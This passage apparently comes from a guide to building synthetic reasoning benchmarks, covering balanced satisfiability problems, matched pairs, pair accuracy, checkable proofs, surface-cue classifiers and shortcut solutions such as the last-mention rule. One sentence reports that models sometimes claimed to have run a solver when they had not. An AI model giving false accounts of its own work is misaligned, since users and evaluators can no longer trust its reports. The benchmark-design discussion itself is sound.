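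Including equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable problems helps, but a rule that picks its answer from a problem's difficulty level or size can still score above 50%. For example, if 90 of 100 small problems and 10 of 100 large ones are solvable, half of the 200 problems are solvable, but a rule that answers "solvable" for every small problem and "unsolvable" for every large one scores 90%.

The builder can fix this by setting a quota for each combination of size and difficulty setting, half solvable and half unsolvable, then generating problems until both halves are full and discarding the surplus. Each quota needs to cover a single size or a very narrow range. SATBench's medium level, for example, covers puzzles with 20 to 30 conditions, so it could be balanced overall even if most of its 20-condition puzzles were solvable and most of its 30-condition puzzles were not.

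The random 75-variable formulas in the first experiment by Zhang, Chen and Chen show how strong this drift can be. All of them were satisfiable at 3.5 clauses per variable, and none were at 5. Most of the change happens around 4.26 clauses per variable, where the formulas are also hardest for solvers.

Most of the models didn't count clauses as a shortcut, although it would have worked very well. They leaned towards "satisfiable" at all five ratios. GPT-5 did answer "satisfiable" less often as the number of clauses increased, but the decline started later and was much more gradual than the actual decline in the share of satisfiable instances. o1 tended to err towards "unsatisfiable".

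Zhang, Chen and Chen then collected unsatisfiable formulas from a range where they are rare. They generated formulas with 3.5 to 4 clauses per variable and discarded the satisfiable ones until they had 70 unsatisfiable formulas at each of 13 sizes, from 5 to 140 variables. Always answering "satisfiable" scores zero on this set. The share of formulas that models recognized as unsatisfiable dropped sharply from 25 variables upwards, though GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model did better than the rest. Each formula still needed a satisfiable partner, because a model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would get full marks on this set alone.

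### Pairs that differ by one edit

The strictest form of balancing uses matched pairs rather than whole groups of problems of the same size. The builder makes two almost identical problems, one solvable and one not, so no property they share can be used to tell them apart.

The idea is older than today's language models. Selsam, Lamm and colleagues (2018), in *Learning a SAT Solver from Single-Bit Supervision*, wanted to train a neural network, NeuroSAT, to judge whether formulas are satisfiable. They worried that it would learn "crude statistics" of the formulas instead of anything about logic, so they generated pairs as follows:

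1. Add random clauses one at a time, running a solver after each, until the formula first becomes unsatisfiable. This is the unsatisfiable member.
2. In the last clause, flip one literal, which means changing a variable to its negation or the reverse. This is the satisfiable member.

The second step, flipping one literal in the last clause, always makes the formula satisfiable. Before that clause was added, the formula had at least one solution. That solution must make the last clause false, since otherwise the formula would still be satisfiable. A clause joins its literals with "or", so it is false only if all of them are false. Flipping any one of them therefore makes the clause true, and the same solution satisfies the whole formula.

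With 40 variables, these formulas have almost 200 clauses and about a thousand literals, and the two formulas in a pair differ in one literal. A standard network for processing sequences couldn't exceed 50% accuracy even on the formulas it had trained on. NeuroSAT, which passes information back and forth between clauses and literals, reached 85% on new formulas.

Zhang, Chen and Chen derive a satisfiable formula from each of their unsatisfiable ones by making one small edit. They first try flipping a literal, then replacing a literal with one that uses a different variable, and finally deleting a clause, stopping as soon as the solver finds that the edited formula is satisfiable. This procedure succeeded for every formula.

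In *SATQuest*, a set of tasks built from formulas with 3 to 16 variables, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) also begin with an unsatisfiable formula, but they flip as many literals as needed to make it satisfiable. The two formulas in a pair can therefore differ in several places, but they have the same number of clauses and literals. Every formula has exactly four clauses per variable.

### Pair accuracy

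Pair accuracy is a stricter score for paired instances. It counts a pair only if the model answers both instances correctly. Zhang, Chen and Chen call it the Accurate Differentiation Rate.

Let *s* be the share of solvable members that a model gets right and *u* the share of unsolvable ones. Ordinary accuracy is (*s* + *u*)/2. The values of *s* and *u* set bounds on pair accuracy, *P*, but don't determine it, because *P* also depends on whether the mistakes fall in the same pairs.

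The upper bound is simple. Whenever both members are right, the solvable one is right, so *P* can't be more than *s*, and for the same reason it can't be more than *u*. For the lower bound, we count the spoiled pairs. A share 1 − *s* of pairs has a mistake on the solvable member and a share 1 − *u* has one on the unsolvable member. Even if the mistakes never fall in the same pair, they spoil at most (1 − *s*) + (1 − *u*) of the pairs, which leaves at least *s* + *u* − 1. Putting these together:

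max(0, *s* + *u* − 1) ≤ *P* ≤ min(*s*, *u*)

The lower bound, *s* + *u* − 1, equals the chance-corrected accuracy for balanced yes/no problems. NeuroSAT correctly classified 73% of satisfiable formulas and 96% of unsatisfiable ones. Nobody reported its pair accuracy, but it must be between 69% and 73%.

If a model's mistakes on the two members are unrelated, *P* is just *s* × *u*. The following cases show how different kinds of behavior score:

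| Behavior | Solvable right | Unsolvable right | Accuracy | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "solvable" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin for each problem | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Answers "solvable" at random 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 50% | 9% |
| Gives both members the same answer, which varies from pair to pair | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gets all solvable problems and 60% of unsolvable ones | 100% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
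| Solves 60% of pairs and tosses coins for the rest | 80% | 80% | 80% | 70% |

The first four rows all have an accuracy of 50%, but only the coin-tosser gets both members right in 25% of pairs. A pair accuracy clearly below 25% is therefore a sign that the model tends to give both members the same answer. Usually this means that it leans heavily towards one answer, but a model that judged formulas by their number of clauses would also give both members the same answer and score zero, without favoring either answer overall. These two cases can be distinguished by comparing accuracy on solvable and unsolvable members. A model that leans heavily towards one answer will have one accuracy near 100% and the other near 0%, while a model that judges by the number of clauses will have both near 50%.

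The number of pairs is often small, which makes it hard to distinguish a modest score from chance. With 70 pairs, random guessing has an expected score of 25% and a standard error of about five points, so any score from 15% to 35% is consistent with guessing.

The 25% figure also assumes that the model sees each problem separately. If both problems in a pair appear in one prompt and the model can work out that exactly one is solvable, blindly guessing which one gets half of the pairs right.

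### Results by number of variables

Zhang, Chen and Chen describe pair accuracy as close to 100% on the smallest formulas. That can only be true of the better models, because pair accuracy can't exceed accuracy on unsatisfiable formulas, which the paper also reports varied widely at 5 and 10 variables. At 25 variables and above, ordinary accuracy had mostly fallen to around 50%, and pair accuracy was typically below 20% for models without special training in reasoning. Any single score of 18% could be luck, but several models had similar scores at several sizes, and the models generally tended to answer "satisfiable", so one-sided answering is the likely cause.

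GPT-5 got 79% of pairs right at 25 variables. At 50 variables it got 35%, but only about a fifth of its runs finished before timing out. The 35% is probably too high, since the runs that finished were likely mostly on easier formulas. Anyone reporting pair accuracy should say how they counted unfinished answers, because dropping them can give a very different result from counting them as wrong.

The researchers repeated the test with two literals per clause instead of three. A fast algorithm can solve these simpler formulas at any size. GPT-5's pair accuracy stayed high up to 50 variables, the largest size tested, while Claude Opus 4's fell almost to zero beyond 10. So the inherent difficulty of three-literal formulas doesn't fully explain the failures on them.

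They also translated the three-literal pairs into vertex cover problems, which ask whether a given number of nodes in a network can touch every link, without changing the correct answers. At 25 variables, GPT-5's pair accuracy fell from 79% to around 27%, about what random guessing would produce. Its skill may depend on the notation, but the translation also makes each problem larger, which alone could explain the drop.

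Zhang, Chen and Chen argue that pair accuracy reveals failures that ordinary scores hide. It often does when a model favors one answer, but it can also add very little. In a small test on graph coloring, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 77% and a pair accuracy of 60%, which they take as another case of ordinary scores overstating reasoning. GPT-5's recall was 76% on one class, which implies 78% on the other. If its mistakes within each pair were unrelated, its pair accuracy would be 0.76 × 0.78, or about 59%. The observed 60% therefore adds hardly any information beyond the two class accuracies. It is lower than 77% mainly because both answers in a pair must be correct.

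### What can go wrong with pairs

Matched pairs remove the cues that both members share, but the edit can introduce new ones, especially if it always goes in the same direction. Zhang, Chen and Chen always make the satisfiable member by editing the unsatisfiable one, sometimes by deleting a clause. At 100 variables, their unsatisfiable formulas have 350, 360, 370, 380, 390 or 400 clauses, so a formula with 349 would have to be satisfiable. This affects only some pairs, because they deleted a clause only when the other two edits had failed. A builder can easily avoid the problem by using only edits that keep all the counts the same, or by making half of the pairs from solvable problems that are edited until they become unsolvable.

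Keeping the counts the same doesn't solve everything either. Selsam and colleagues ran a second experiment in which each unsatisfiable formula contained one of three small contradictions, made of three to nine clauses. As before, its satisfiable partner differed only in one flipped literal, which removed the contradiction. A network trained on these pairs got 100% right, compared with NeuroSAT's 85%, so its pair accuracy was also 100%.

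The network had apparently learned to recognize the three contradictions. Selsam and colleagues say that, as far as they know, it was only memorizing patterns, and they didn't expect it to handle other contradictions. Planting a contradiction is a convenient way to guarantee that a problem is unsolvable, but if the generator draws from a short list of contradictions, a model can reach even perfect pair accuracy by spotting a familiar pattern.

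Paired formulas are also unusual. In the original NeuroSAT construction, every assignment that satisfies the earlier clauses of the unsatisfiable formula makes all the literals in its last clause false. The satisfiable formula's solutions therefore all agree on the variables in that clause, which needn't be true of an ordinary satisfiable formula. A search that settles on the wrong values for those variables will fail. Flipping one literal in the clause would also leave the formula with no solution.

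Forcing a balance at each size has a similar effect. All the random formulas that Zhang, Chen and Chen generated with 75 variables and 3.5 clauses per variable were satisfiable, so an unsatisfiable one at that ratio is rare. It may be unsatisfiable because of a small group of conflicting clauses, which could make it easier or harder to solve than a typical unsatisfiable formula. A benchmark builder can check this by comparing how much work a solver does on the selected formulas and on ordinary ones. It also helps to report results on an unfiltered sample from the generator, with separate accuracies for solvable and unsolvable problems.

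Finally, solvable and unsolvable problems rarely occur in equal numbers in practice. Staff timetabling problems, for example, usually have a solution. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of solvable problems and 90% of unsolvable ones. On a balanced benchmark, 90% of the problems it labels unsolvable really are. But if only 50 of 1,000 real problems are unsolvable, the model correctly rejects 45 of them and wrongly rejects 95 of the 950 solvable ones, so only 45 of its 140 rejections, or 32%, are correct.

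Even so, making the benchmark as lopsided as real life would again let a constant answer score well. If the benchmark reports accuracy on solvable instances (*s*) and unsolvable instances (*u*) separately, users who know that a share *p* of their own problems is solvable can calculate the expected accuracy as *ps* + (1 − *p*)*u*. Pair accuracy can't be converted in this way.

### Asking for a solution or a proof

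All of these difficulties are worse when the model only has to answer yes or no, because half of its blind guesses will be right. A benchmark can instead require a solution with every yes and a proof that none exists with every no.

Asking models to back up their answers is straightforward for solvable problems, and it can change the results a lot. When Wei and colleagues did this, Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly called 83.0% of the solvable puzzles solvable but produced a valid solution for only 46.1%. For o4-mini, the figures were 95.0% and 73.2%. The models apparently called many puzzles solvable without having found a solution. On unsolvable puzzles, where the model had to explain the contradiction, Claude's score dropped only from 66.4% to 61.1%.

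Some of that gap may come from the grading. GPT-4o extracted the solution from each explanation, with instructions to treat any unmentioned variable as false. Human checkers agreed with its verdicts in 93% of a sample of 100, and the main error they found was that it had missed part of a solution and rejected a sound explanation. This probably doesn't account for a gap of 37 points, but checking by program would be better. Zhao and colleagues have the model give its solution as a string of zeros and ones, one for each variable, and a program checks the string against the formula. The program accepts any valid solution, not just the one the solver found.

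Checking what supports an answer matters more for unsolvable problems, because a correct "no" may only mean that the model looked for a solution and didn't find one. NeuroSAT, for example, answers "unsatisfiable" with low confidence by default and switches to "satisfiable" when it finds a solution. It was right on 73% of satisfiable formulas, and the researchers could extract a working solution from its internal state for 70%, so nearly all of its correct "satisfiable" answers were backed by a solution. It was also right on 96% of unsatisfiable formulas, but had no proof for any of those answers.

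One kind of evidence a program can check is a minimal unsatisfiable subset, a set of conditions that can't all hold but could if we removed any one. In the example with the talks, the three conditions that keep Ann, Ben and Cal in different halves of the day form such a set. To check an answer, a solver confirms that the set has no solution and that leaving out any single condition gives it one.

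Without the word "minimal", a model could name every condition in the problem and always be right, which would be another constant answer. Even with it, naming every condition is correct whenever the full set of conditions is minimal, so the builder should still compute how that answer scores.

For almost every model, the two hardest tasks that Zhao and colleagues set were finding these subsets and finding a minimal set of clauses to remove so that the rest could be satisfied. Part of the difficulty may come from the answer format, which uses one digit for each clause. The researchers warn that small models may struggle to produce long strings in the right format. They also noticed that on complex formulas models sometimes claimed to have run a solver when they hadn't. Such claims don't affect the grading, because the program checks only the subset.

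A correct subset locates the contradiction but doesn't show that the model could derive it. To test that, the benchmark would have to require a complete proof, in which each step follows from earlier ones by a stated rule, and run a proof checker on it. A solution needs only one value per variable, but a proof that there is no solution can be very long, so a model might fail because it ran out of space. Reporting the plain yes-or-no accuracy next to the stricter score makes it easier to see how much of the loss comes from requiring a proof.

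Undetermined problems can have checkable evidence too. A model can show that the conditions don't determine whether Ann speaks in the morning by giving two timetables, one in which she does and one in which she doesn't, and a program can check that both meet the conditions. Ill-posed problems have no comparable evidence, so a person has to judge whether the model's objection is fair. A benchmark that relies on a solver for its answers should leave out ill-posed problems or score them separately.

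## Finding surface cues that predict the answer

A benchmark can have equal numbers of solvable and unsolvable problems at every size and still give the answers away through something else that is easy to count, such as the number of facts or the word "not" in the question. The builder can look for these surface cues before testing any language model:

1. List properties that a program can count without solving the problem. For Alice-style problems, these include the numbers of facts, rules and negations, the average number of conditions per rule, and how often the adjective in the question appears in the rules.
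2. Fit a simple classifier that sees only these numbers and predicts the answer.
3. Score the classifier on instances it wasn't fitted to, and compare the result with the trivial baseline.
4. If the classifier does better, find out which property it relies on, change the generator and repeat the test on new instances.

With thirty properties and only a few hundred instances, a classifier will find some patterns by chance. The usual protection is five-fold cross-validation, in which the builder splits the instances into five parts, fits the classifier on four and scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has been used for scoring. Both members of a matched pair should go into the same part. Otherwise the classifier can learn one member's answer and predict the same answer for its nearly identical partner, which lowers the score and can hide a real cue.

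*Measuring Artifact Reliance in Machine-Generated Text Detectors* (2026) applies a similar test to collections of human and machine writing, using 27 features. Scoring the features together shows whether a cue exists, and scoring each one separately shows which feature it is. Finding no cue rules out only the features tested. In two collections of abstracts, four formatting features were almost useless for telling human from machine writing, but a classifier that used word frequencies scored at least 0.99 out of 1, mainly because the two kinds of text differed in average word length.

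### PetriBench as a worked case

PetriBench needed this test because its generator builds the answer to most questions into the Petri net. To make a net unbounded, for example, it adds a structure in which tokens can multiply, which might change the net's size in a recognizable way. Koussios and colleagues also shuffled the numbering of each net's parts before writing it out as text, because the original numbers could have shown the order in which the generator added the parts.

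A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which move tokens when they "fire". Arcs connect places and transitions. The features were the numbers of places, transitions, arcs and starting tokens; the numbers of places that start with and without tokens; the fewest and most tokens in any place at the start; and how many arcs carry one token or two. For questions with whole-number answers, the researchers added the numbers stated in the question, such as a limit on the number of firings.

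They fitted a separate linear model for each task, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The yes/no tasks used logistic regression, and the whole-number tasks used ridge regression, rounded to the nearest integer. Both methods penalize large weights, which reduces overfitting. The researchers chose the strength of the penalty using only the four parts they were fitting to, so the held-out part couldn't influence it. These are the gains over the trivial baseline:

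| Task | What the question asks | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Boundedness | Does the number of tokens have an upper limit? | −3.83 |
| Deadlock | Can the net get stuck? | −4.83 |
| L0 liveness | Is a given transition unable ever to fire? | +4.00 |
| L4 liveness | Can a given transition always fire again eventually? | +2.50 |
| Reachable markings | How many states can the net reach within a set number of firings? | +0.08 |
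| Minimum token steps | How few firings put enough tokens in a given place? | +1.08 |

If each yes/no task pools its 600 questions from all three difficulty levels, the gains match whole numbers of questions, and the 4.00-point gain is 24 extra correct answers. Guessing on 600 balanced questions has a standard error of about two points, so this result is about two standard errors above chance. With four yes/no tasks, there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one would do this well by luck. Testing on 6,000 new L0 questions, which are easy to generate, would help show whether the gain is due to luck, because the standard error would fall to about 0.65 points.

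The negative gains probably come from how the balanced set is split, not from features that predict the opposite answer. If the held-out part happens to contain slightly more yes-questions, the other four parts contain slightly more no-questions. A model trained on those four parts with uninformative features will then tend to answer "no" and score below 50% on the held-out part.

Koussios and colleagues conclude only that basic statistics about size, tokens and arcs don't reveal the answers, which is fair. A linear model can miss a cue that depends on a combination of features. If many arcs meant "yes" in small nets and "no" in large ones, the two effects could cancel out. A small decision tree would catch this, and so would a separate linear model for each difficulty level. The feature list also doesn't distinguish arcs into a transition from arcs out of it, or describe how the transition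 in the question is connected.

The test is weakest for the whole-number tasks. A ridge regression that predicts 47 when the answer is 46 gets no credit, so the gain can be near zero even when the features narrow the answer down a lot. Reporting the average error next to the exact-match score would fix this.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Some cues follow from logic, so they appear even when the builder makes no mistake. In Alice-style problems, the rules contain no negation, so adding a rule can create a proof but can't remove one. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect the chance of a "yes" to rise roughly with the number of rules, unless the dataset was built specifically to prevent it.

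Facts work the same way, since a fact is a rule with no conditions. Longer rules have the opposite effect, because a rule with three conditions is harder to trigger than one with a single condition. Zhang and colleagues combine these into a "branching factor", the average number of adjectives per rule, with each fact counted as a rule containing one adjective. In their random problems, "yes" became less common as the branching factor rose.

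To find out whether a model would learn such cues instead of the logic, they first checked that BERT could carry out the logic. They set its weights by hand to apply the rules round by round, and this version solved every problem up to ten steps deep. So ordinary training could in principle have found a correct solution.

They then trained BERT on two datasets of 560,000 problems each, with equal numbers at every depth from 0 to 6. One came from their rule-first generator, which computes the answers from random facts and rules, and the other from their label-first generator, which starts with the answers. On new problems from the generator it had trained on, BERT got at least 95.5% right at every depth. The following table shows its accuracy on problems from other generators:

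| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | Label-first | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-first | Rule-first | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Both | Label-first with more alternative proofs | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

Training on both generators gave high accuracy on both, but a small change to the label-first generator brought the failure back. A builder who tested only on new problems from the training generator would have missed the failure.

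These failures don't identify the cue, so Zhang and colleagues removed one. They discarded rule-first problems until half of those with any given number of rules had the answer "yes", while keeping each number of rules as common as before. This left accuracies at depth 6 as follows:

| Trained on | Rule-first test | Balanced rule-first test | Label-first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-first | 95.5% | 88.3% | 57.3% |
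| Balanced rule-first | 97.0% | 94.4% | 68.1% |

Zhang and colleagues argue that only reliance on the rule count can explain the first model's drop from 95.5% to 88.3%, since the problems in the balanced test are drawn from the ordinary one. This claim seems a little too strong. The model trained on balanced data also scored 2.6 points lower on the balanced test, so the problems in that test are probably somewhat harder, though the first model's drop of 7.2 points is much larger. Balancing also raised accuracy on the label-first problems by about 11 points, but only to 68.1%, and other cues presumably remained.

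### Why nobody can remove every cue

Balancing by discarding becomes expensive when a cue is strong. Suppose a share *p* of the problems with some property have the answer "yes", where *p* is more than half. The builder can keep all the no-problems and an equal number of yes-problems, which is a share 2(1 − *p*) of the total. To end up with the original number, the generator has to produce *k* times as many problems, where

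*k* = 1 / (2(1 − *p*))

Zhang and colleagues calculated *k* for three cues in their rule-first problems. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% had the answer "yes", so *k* is about 5.5. Among those that also had a branching factor between 2.65 and 2.75, the share was 97.5% and *k* was 20. Among those that also had exactly 58 rules, the share was 99.1% and *k* was about 56. Some other combinations would be worse. Even when balancing only the rule count, they stopped at 80 rules, because going up to 110 would have meant generating over 100 times as many problems.

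They conclude that removing many cues together is infeasible. That is reasonable for this method when the goal is training data, which needs hundreds of thousands of problems, but a test set is much smaller. Their computer generated 5.6 million problems in 20 hours, so it could produce 56 candidates for each of 5,000 test problems in about an hour. A benchmark builder can therefore balance a few known cues together, though each further cue multiplies the number of combinations of cue values to fill.

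A realistic aim is to remove properties of the text that are much easier to compute than the answer. Removing every property that predicts the answer is impossible, because the list of possible cues is endless and the correct answer is itself a property of the text.

### Balancing by editing

Editing problems can be more efficient than discarding them. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, took problems from the same two kinds of generator and made an edited copy of each with the opposite answer. The copies resemble the matched pairs used for satisfiability problems, but they were made to train small models without cues.

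To make an unprovable problem provable, their program adds a rule that completes a proof and deletes another rule with the same conclusion. To make a provable problem unprovable, it usually deletes a rule that the proof needs and adds a decoy that reaches the same conclusion from conditions that can't all hold. Rule-first problems often have several proofs, so the program may need to repeat this many times to break them all.

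Vompa and Tammet measured how strongly each property predicted the answer before editing and after combining the originals with their copies. They used the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation:

| Property | Rule-first, before | Rule-first, after | Label-first, before | Label-first, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | 0.019 | 0.416 | 0.004 |
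| Number of facts | 0.123 | 0.030 | −0.171 | 0.001 |
| Rules that conclude what the question asks about | 0.486 | 0.131 | 0.090 | −0.022 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.139 | −0.100 | 0.437 | 0.003 |
| Branching factor | 0.082 | −0.021 | 0.102 | −0.003 |

Vompa and Tammet call plain counts "superficial" features. They call ratios and the branching factor "structural" because computing them takes more than addition. In the label-first problems, the edits nearly eliminated the correlation between both kinds of feature and the answer. In the rule-first problems, the ratio of rules to facts remained almost as correlated with the answer as before, and the number of rules that conclude what the question asks about still predicted the answer. If this number of rules followed a bell curve for each answer, a correlation of 0.486 would let someone guess about 71% of the answers correctly, and a correlation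 of 0.131 would let them guess about 55%.

Before editing, the number of facts correlated with the answer in opposite directions in the two datasets. A benchmark builder therefore can't rely on intuition or on another generator's results to know which answer a cue will favor.

Low correlations in the combined data can also hide a cue. Among the edited copies of rule-first problems, the correlation between the number of rules and the answer was −0.247, almost the reverse of the correlation among the originals. The two cancel out, but as Vompa and Tammet point out, a model that learned to recognize the copies could use one rule of thumb for the originals and the opposite one for the copies. A builder can check whether the copies are recognizable by training a classifier to separate them from the originals.

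Vompa and Tammet also found that balancing problems by depth can create a cue. Depth has no obvious meaning for unprovable problems, and earlier work measured it by searching backwards from the question. Even after this balancing, unprovable problems still tended to run out of new conclusions after only a few rounds of applying the rules forwards, unlike provable ones. Vompa and Tammet therefore balanced the problems by the number of forward rounds instead.

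The edits had mixed effects on training. For models that also learned to write out proofs, the edits raised accuracy on label-first problems by about 7 points when the models answered directly. For models that learned only to give answers, the edits made no clear difference on label-first problems and lowered accuracy on new problems from the training generator by about 27 points. Vompa and Tammet suggest that these models had no easy way to start learning without cues.

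Chou and Hoang (2026), in *When Data Imbalance Helps*, found a similar effect in an even simpler task. Small networks had to decide whether the sum of five numbers was odd or even, and the cue was whether the largest number was odd or even. When the cue agreed with the answer half the time, none of 30 two-layer networks learned to solve every problem where the cue was wrong. When it agreed 90% of the time, 23 of 30 did. For one-layer networks with a single attention head, the same change reduced the number that succeeded from 10 of 30 to none.

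To explain their result, Chou and Hoang suggest that a network quickly learns the cue and then has little left to learn from the problems it gets right, so the exceptions dominate its training. They studied toy networks, so the result may not carry over to large models. It also concerns training data. In a test set, a cue that predicts the answer can only make the score harder to interpret.

### Hiding part of the problem

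Checking a list of features finds only the cues that somebody thought to include. Another approach is to hide something essential, such as all the facts and rules, and train a classifier on the remaining text. The classifier should do no better than the trivial baseline. The hypothesis-only tests of 2018 worked this way, and *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026) lists similar findings on other tasks. For example, fact-checking models that see only the claim can compete with models that also see the evidence, and some questions meant to require two pieces of information need only one.

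ProofWriter's negation cue is an extreme case. It scores 94.5% on proved and contradicted statements without the facts or rules. Juran and colleagues ran a similar check on problems from their own generator, using a classifier whose only input was which words the statement contained. It scored 0.48, compared with 0.33 for guessing among three answers.

The cue arose because the generator had no rule for refuting a general statement such as "everyone who is kind is patient", so the answer for such a statement was never "contradicted". Adding two refutation rules lowered the classifier's score to 0.39 on new problems. This is a good example of repairing the generator instead of deleting problems, although a score of 0.39 suggests that a weaker cue remained.

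Cues can also appear when a builder selects or combines problems. Juran and colleagues sorted problems by how many steps every proof had to contain. In the deep set, contradicted statements were negated more often than proved ones by 34 percentage points, compared with 13 in the shallow set. Training on the deep set seemed to help on some tests, but most of the benefit disappeared once half the statements for each answer and depth were negated. In another experiment, one generator supplied the undetermined problems and another supplied the rest, so a problem's style revealed whether its answer was "undetermined".

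In a multiple-choice benchmark, the builder can check for surface cues by hiding the question and leaving only the options. This is useful when a program makes the wrong options by altering the right one. If the options are 24, 23, 25 and 42, then 24 is a good guess because the others look like mistakes someone could make from it. Wrong options written by a language model can also differ in style from the right one. In GooseReason, a training set built by masking part of a text, the masked passage is the right option and a model writes the others. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) checks for differences between them using five features that ignore meaning, including how rare the words are and how much sentence lengths vary.

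### When success without the question is legitimate

A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may still be reasoning well. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 language models only the options from three multiple-choice benchmarks, and all 12 scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions.

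The researchers then read 180 of the models' written explanations for ARC. Some relied on shallow cues, for example, picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. Others recalled relevant facts, eliminated false statements or tried to work out what the missing question was. When models tried to reconstruct the question, their guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time if they answered correctly and 9% of the time if they answered wrongly.

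One question asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle could best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which is one that gives off heat. When shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only one that didn't belong in a kitchen. The researchers fixed this flaw by replacing the engine with another kitchen item, and the model then chose the glass bottle.

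Balepur and colleagues treat the models' written explanations as soft evidence, because an explanation may not be what produced the answer and the models may have seen some of these questions in training. Their objection is still persuasive for questions about the real world, where knowing some science helps a model reconstruct the question. It is weaker for synthetic problems about invented people and arbitrary rules. If the rules are hidden, outside knowledge can't establish whether Alice is reliable, so a score above the baseline is much stronger evidence of a faulty generator.

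### Training on the test set

Asking an existing model to answer with part of the problem hidden shows only what it can already guess, so this test can miss cues that a model could learn to use. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes that builders train a model on the benchmark itself before releasing it, to expose these cues. Cross-validation ensures that the model is scored only on questions it did not train on.

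The questions in their benchmarks are about images and videos. They trained Qwen2-7B, a language model that can't see images, on the text of four fifths of the questions and scored it on the rest, repeating this until each fifth had been scored once. Training raised its score from 24.7% to 42.7% on VSI-Bench, whose templated questions are about distances, sizes and objects in videos of rooms. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions written without templates, its score went from 34.2% to 33.6%. GPT-4o could still answer 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions without the images, presumably from general knowledge.

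The training step revealed cues that the ordinary blind test did not. After training, Qwen2-7B's score rose from 25.5% to 39.1% on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions and from 24.2% to 29.5% on MMStar, a benchmark designed to require images.

Brown and colleagues also trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on features chosen by hand. It trains in seconds and shows which features matter. They found that over half of VSI-Bench's counting questions had the answer "2". An object's name was often enough to predict its size, because objects such as dishwashers barely vary. In CV-Bench, another template-based benchmark, books were the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mentioned them.

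Removing the most predictable questions can make the remaining ones predictable in new ways, so the researchers recommend removing a few, training again and repeating. For VSI-Bench, they used hand-written filters to remove 54% of the questions and released the result. On that version, the score of a model trained on similar questions fell from 44.7% to 32.0% without video and from 57.1% to 48.7% with video. The gap between the two scores widened, whereas removing as many questions at random left it unchanged on average.

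The filters also changed the benchmark's mix of difficulties, removing 85.7% of the medium questions about relative direction but only 2.3% of the easy ones. The builder of a synthetic benchmark can usually avoid this by changing the generator, for example so that "2" is less often the answer to counting questions. The generator can also supply far more training problems than the test set contains, which makes weak cues easier to find. Training on part of the test set is still worthwhile, because selecting the final problems may have introduced cues that the generator's ordinary output lacks.

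### When a cue affects a model's score

A cue inflates a model's score only if the model uses it. A model that has never seen Alice-style problems has no particular reason to answer "yes" when there are 80 rules. Most models tested on random satisfiability problems made little use of the number of clauses, even though it predicted the answer very well. A high score from a feature-only classifier is therefore a warning about the benchmark, but it doesn't show that any given model's score is inflated.

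A model can learn the cue from worked examples in the prompt or from its training data, or it may already have a bias that matches the cue. ProofWriter's cue is dangerous partly because it matches a common bias. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), a model trained only on the hypotheses of human-written problems learned to associate "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" with contradiction. A model with that bias would do well on ProofWriter even if it had never seen a ProofWriter problem.

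Training on problems from the same generator is the greater danger. Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B, a video model, on 10,000 questions generated from other videos using VSI-Bench's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video (from 36.7% to 57.1%) and by 18.8 points without it (from 25.9% to 44.7%). Most of the improvement may therefore have come from learning patterns in the templates, even though the model never saw the test questions. Anyone who publishes a generator should expect other people to train on its output, and should ask whether a high-scoring model was trained that way.

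To check whether a model uses a known cue, the builder can split its results by whether the cue gives the right answer. Juran and colleagues did this for ProofWriter. Small models trained on ordinary generated proofs scored higher overall than models trained on a mixture of problems with verified structure. But on the 22 problems where the negation cue gave the wrong answer, the models trained on the mixture led by 17 points at the smallest size and 10 at the largest.

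A 17-point difference on 22 problems is only about four answers, so the reversal is weak evidence by itself. A builder with a working generator can produce hundreds of problems where the cue misleads. These problems should match the ordinary ones in length and number of steps, since otherwise a lower score might only mean they are harder.

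## Finding instances that a cheaper procedure can solve

A classifier that counts rules and negations can only guess the likely answer. In some benchmarks, a short procedure can instead work out the answer from the content of the problem while skipping most of the reasoning the builder wanted to test. Suppose a story describes forty moves of a key between boxes and then asks where the key is. A reader can answer by looking only at the last move. Counting words would not reveal this shortcut, because the key ends up in a different box in each story.

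A benchmark builder can look for shortcuts by writing them as programs, by altering problems to see whether a model's answer changes as it should, and by reading the model's working.

### Writing rival programs

The Boxes dataset, which Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster published in 2023, has almost exactly this weakness. Each story places objects in seven boxes, describes operations that add, remove or move objects, and asks what one box contains. A short story of this kind might go:

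- The key is in Box 1 and the map is in Box 2.
- Move the key from Box 1 to Box 3.
- Put the cup in Box 1.
- Move the key from Box 3 to Box 2.

A solver can work out what Box 2 contains from only the last sentence that names each object. The key and the map were last put in Box 2 and the cup in Box 1, so Box 2 contains the key and the map. Juran and colleagues found that this last-mention rule is always right on the basic version of the dataset, however long the story is. A perfect score on that version is therefore no evidence that a model can keep track of a changing situation.

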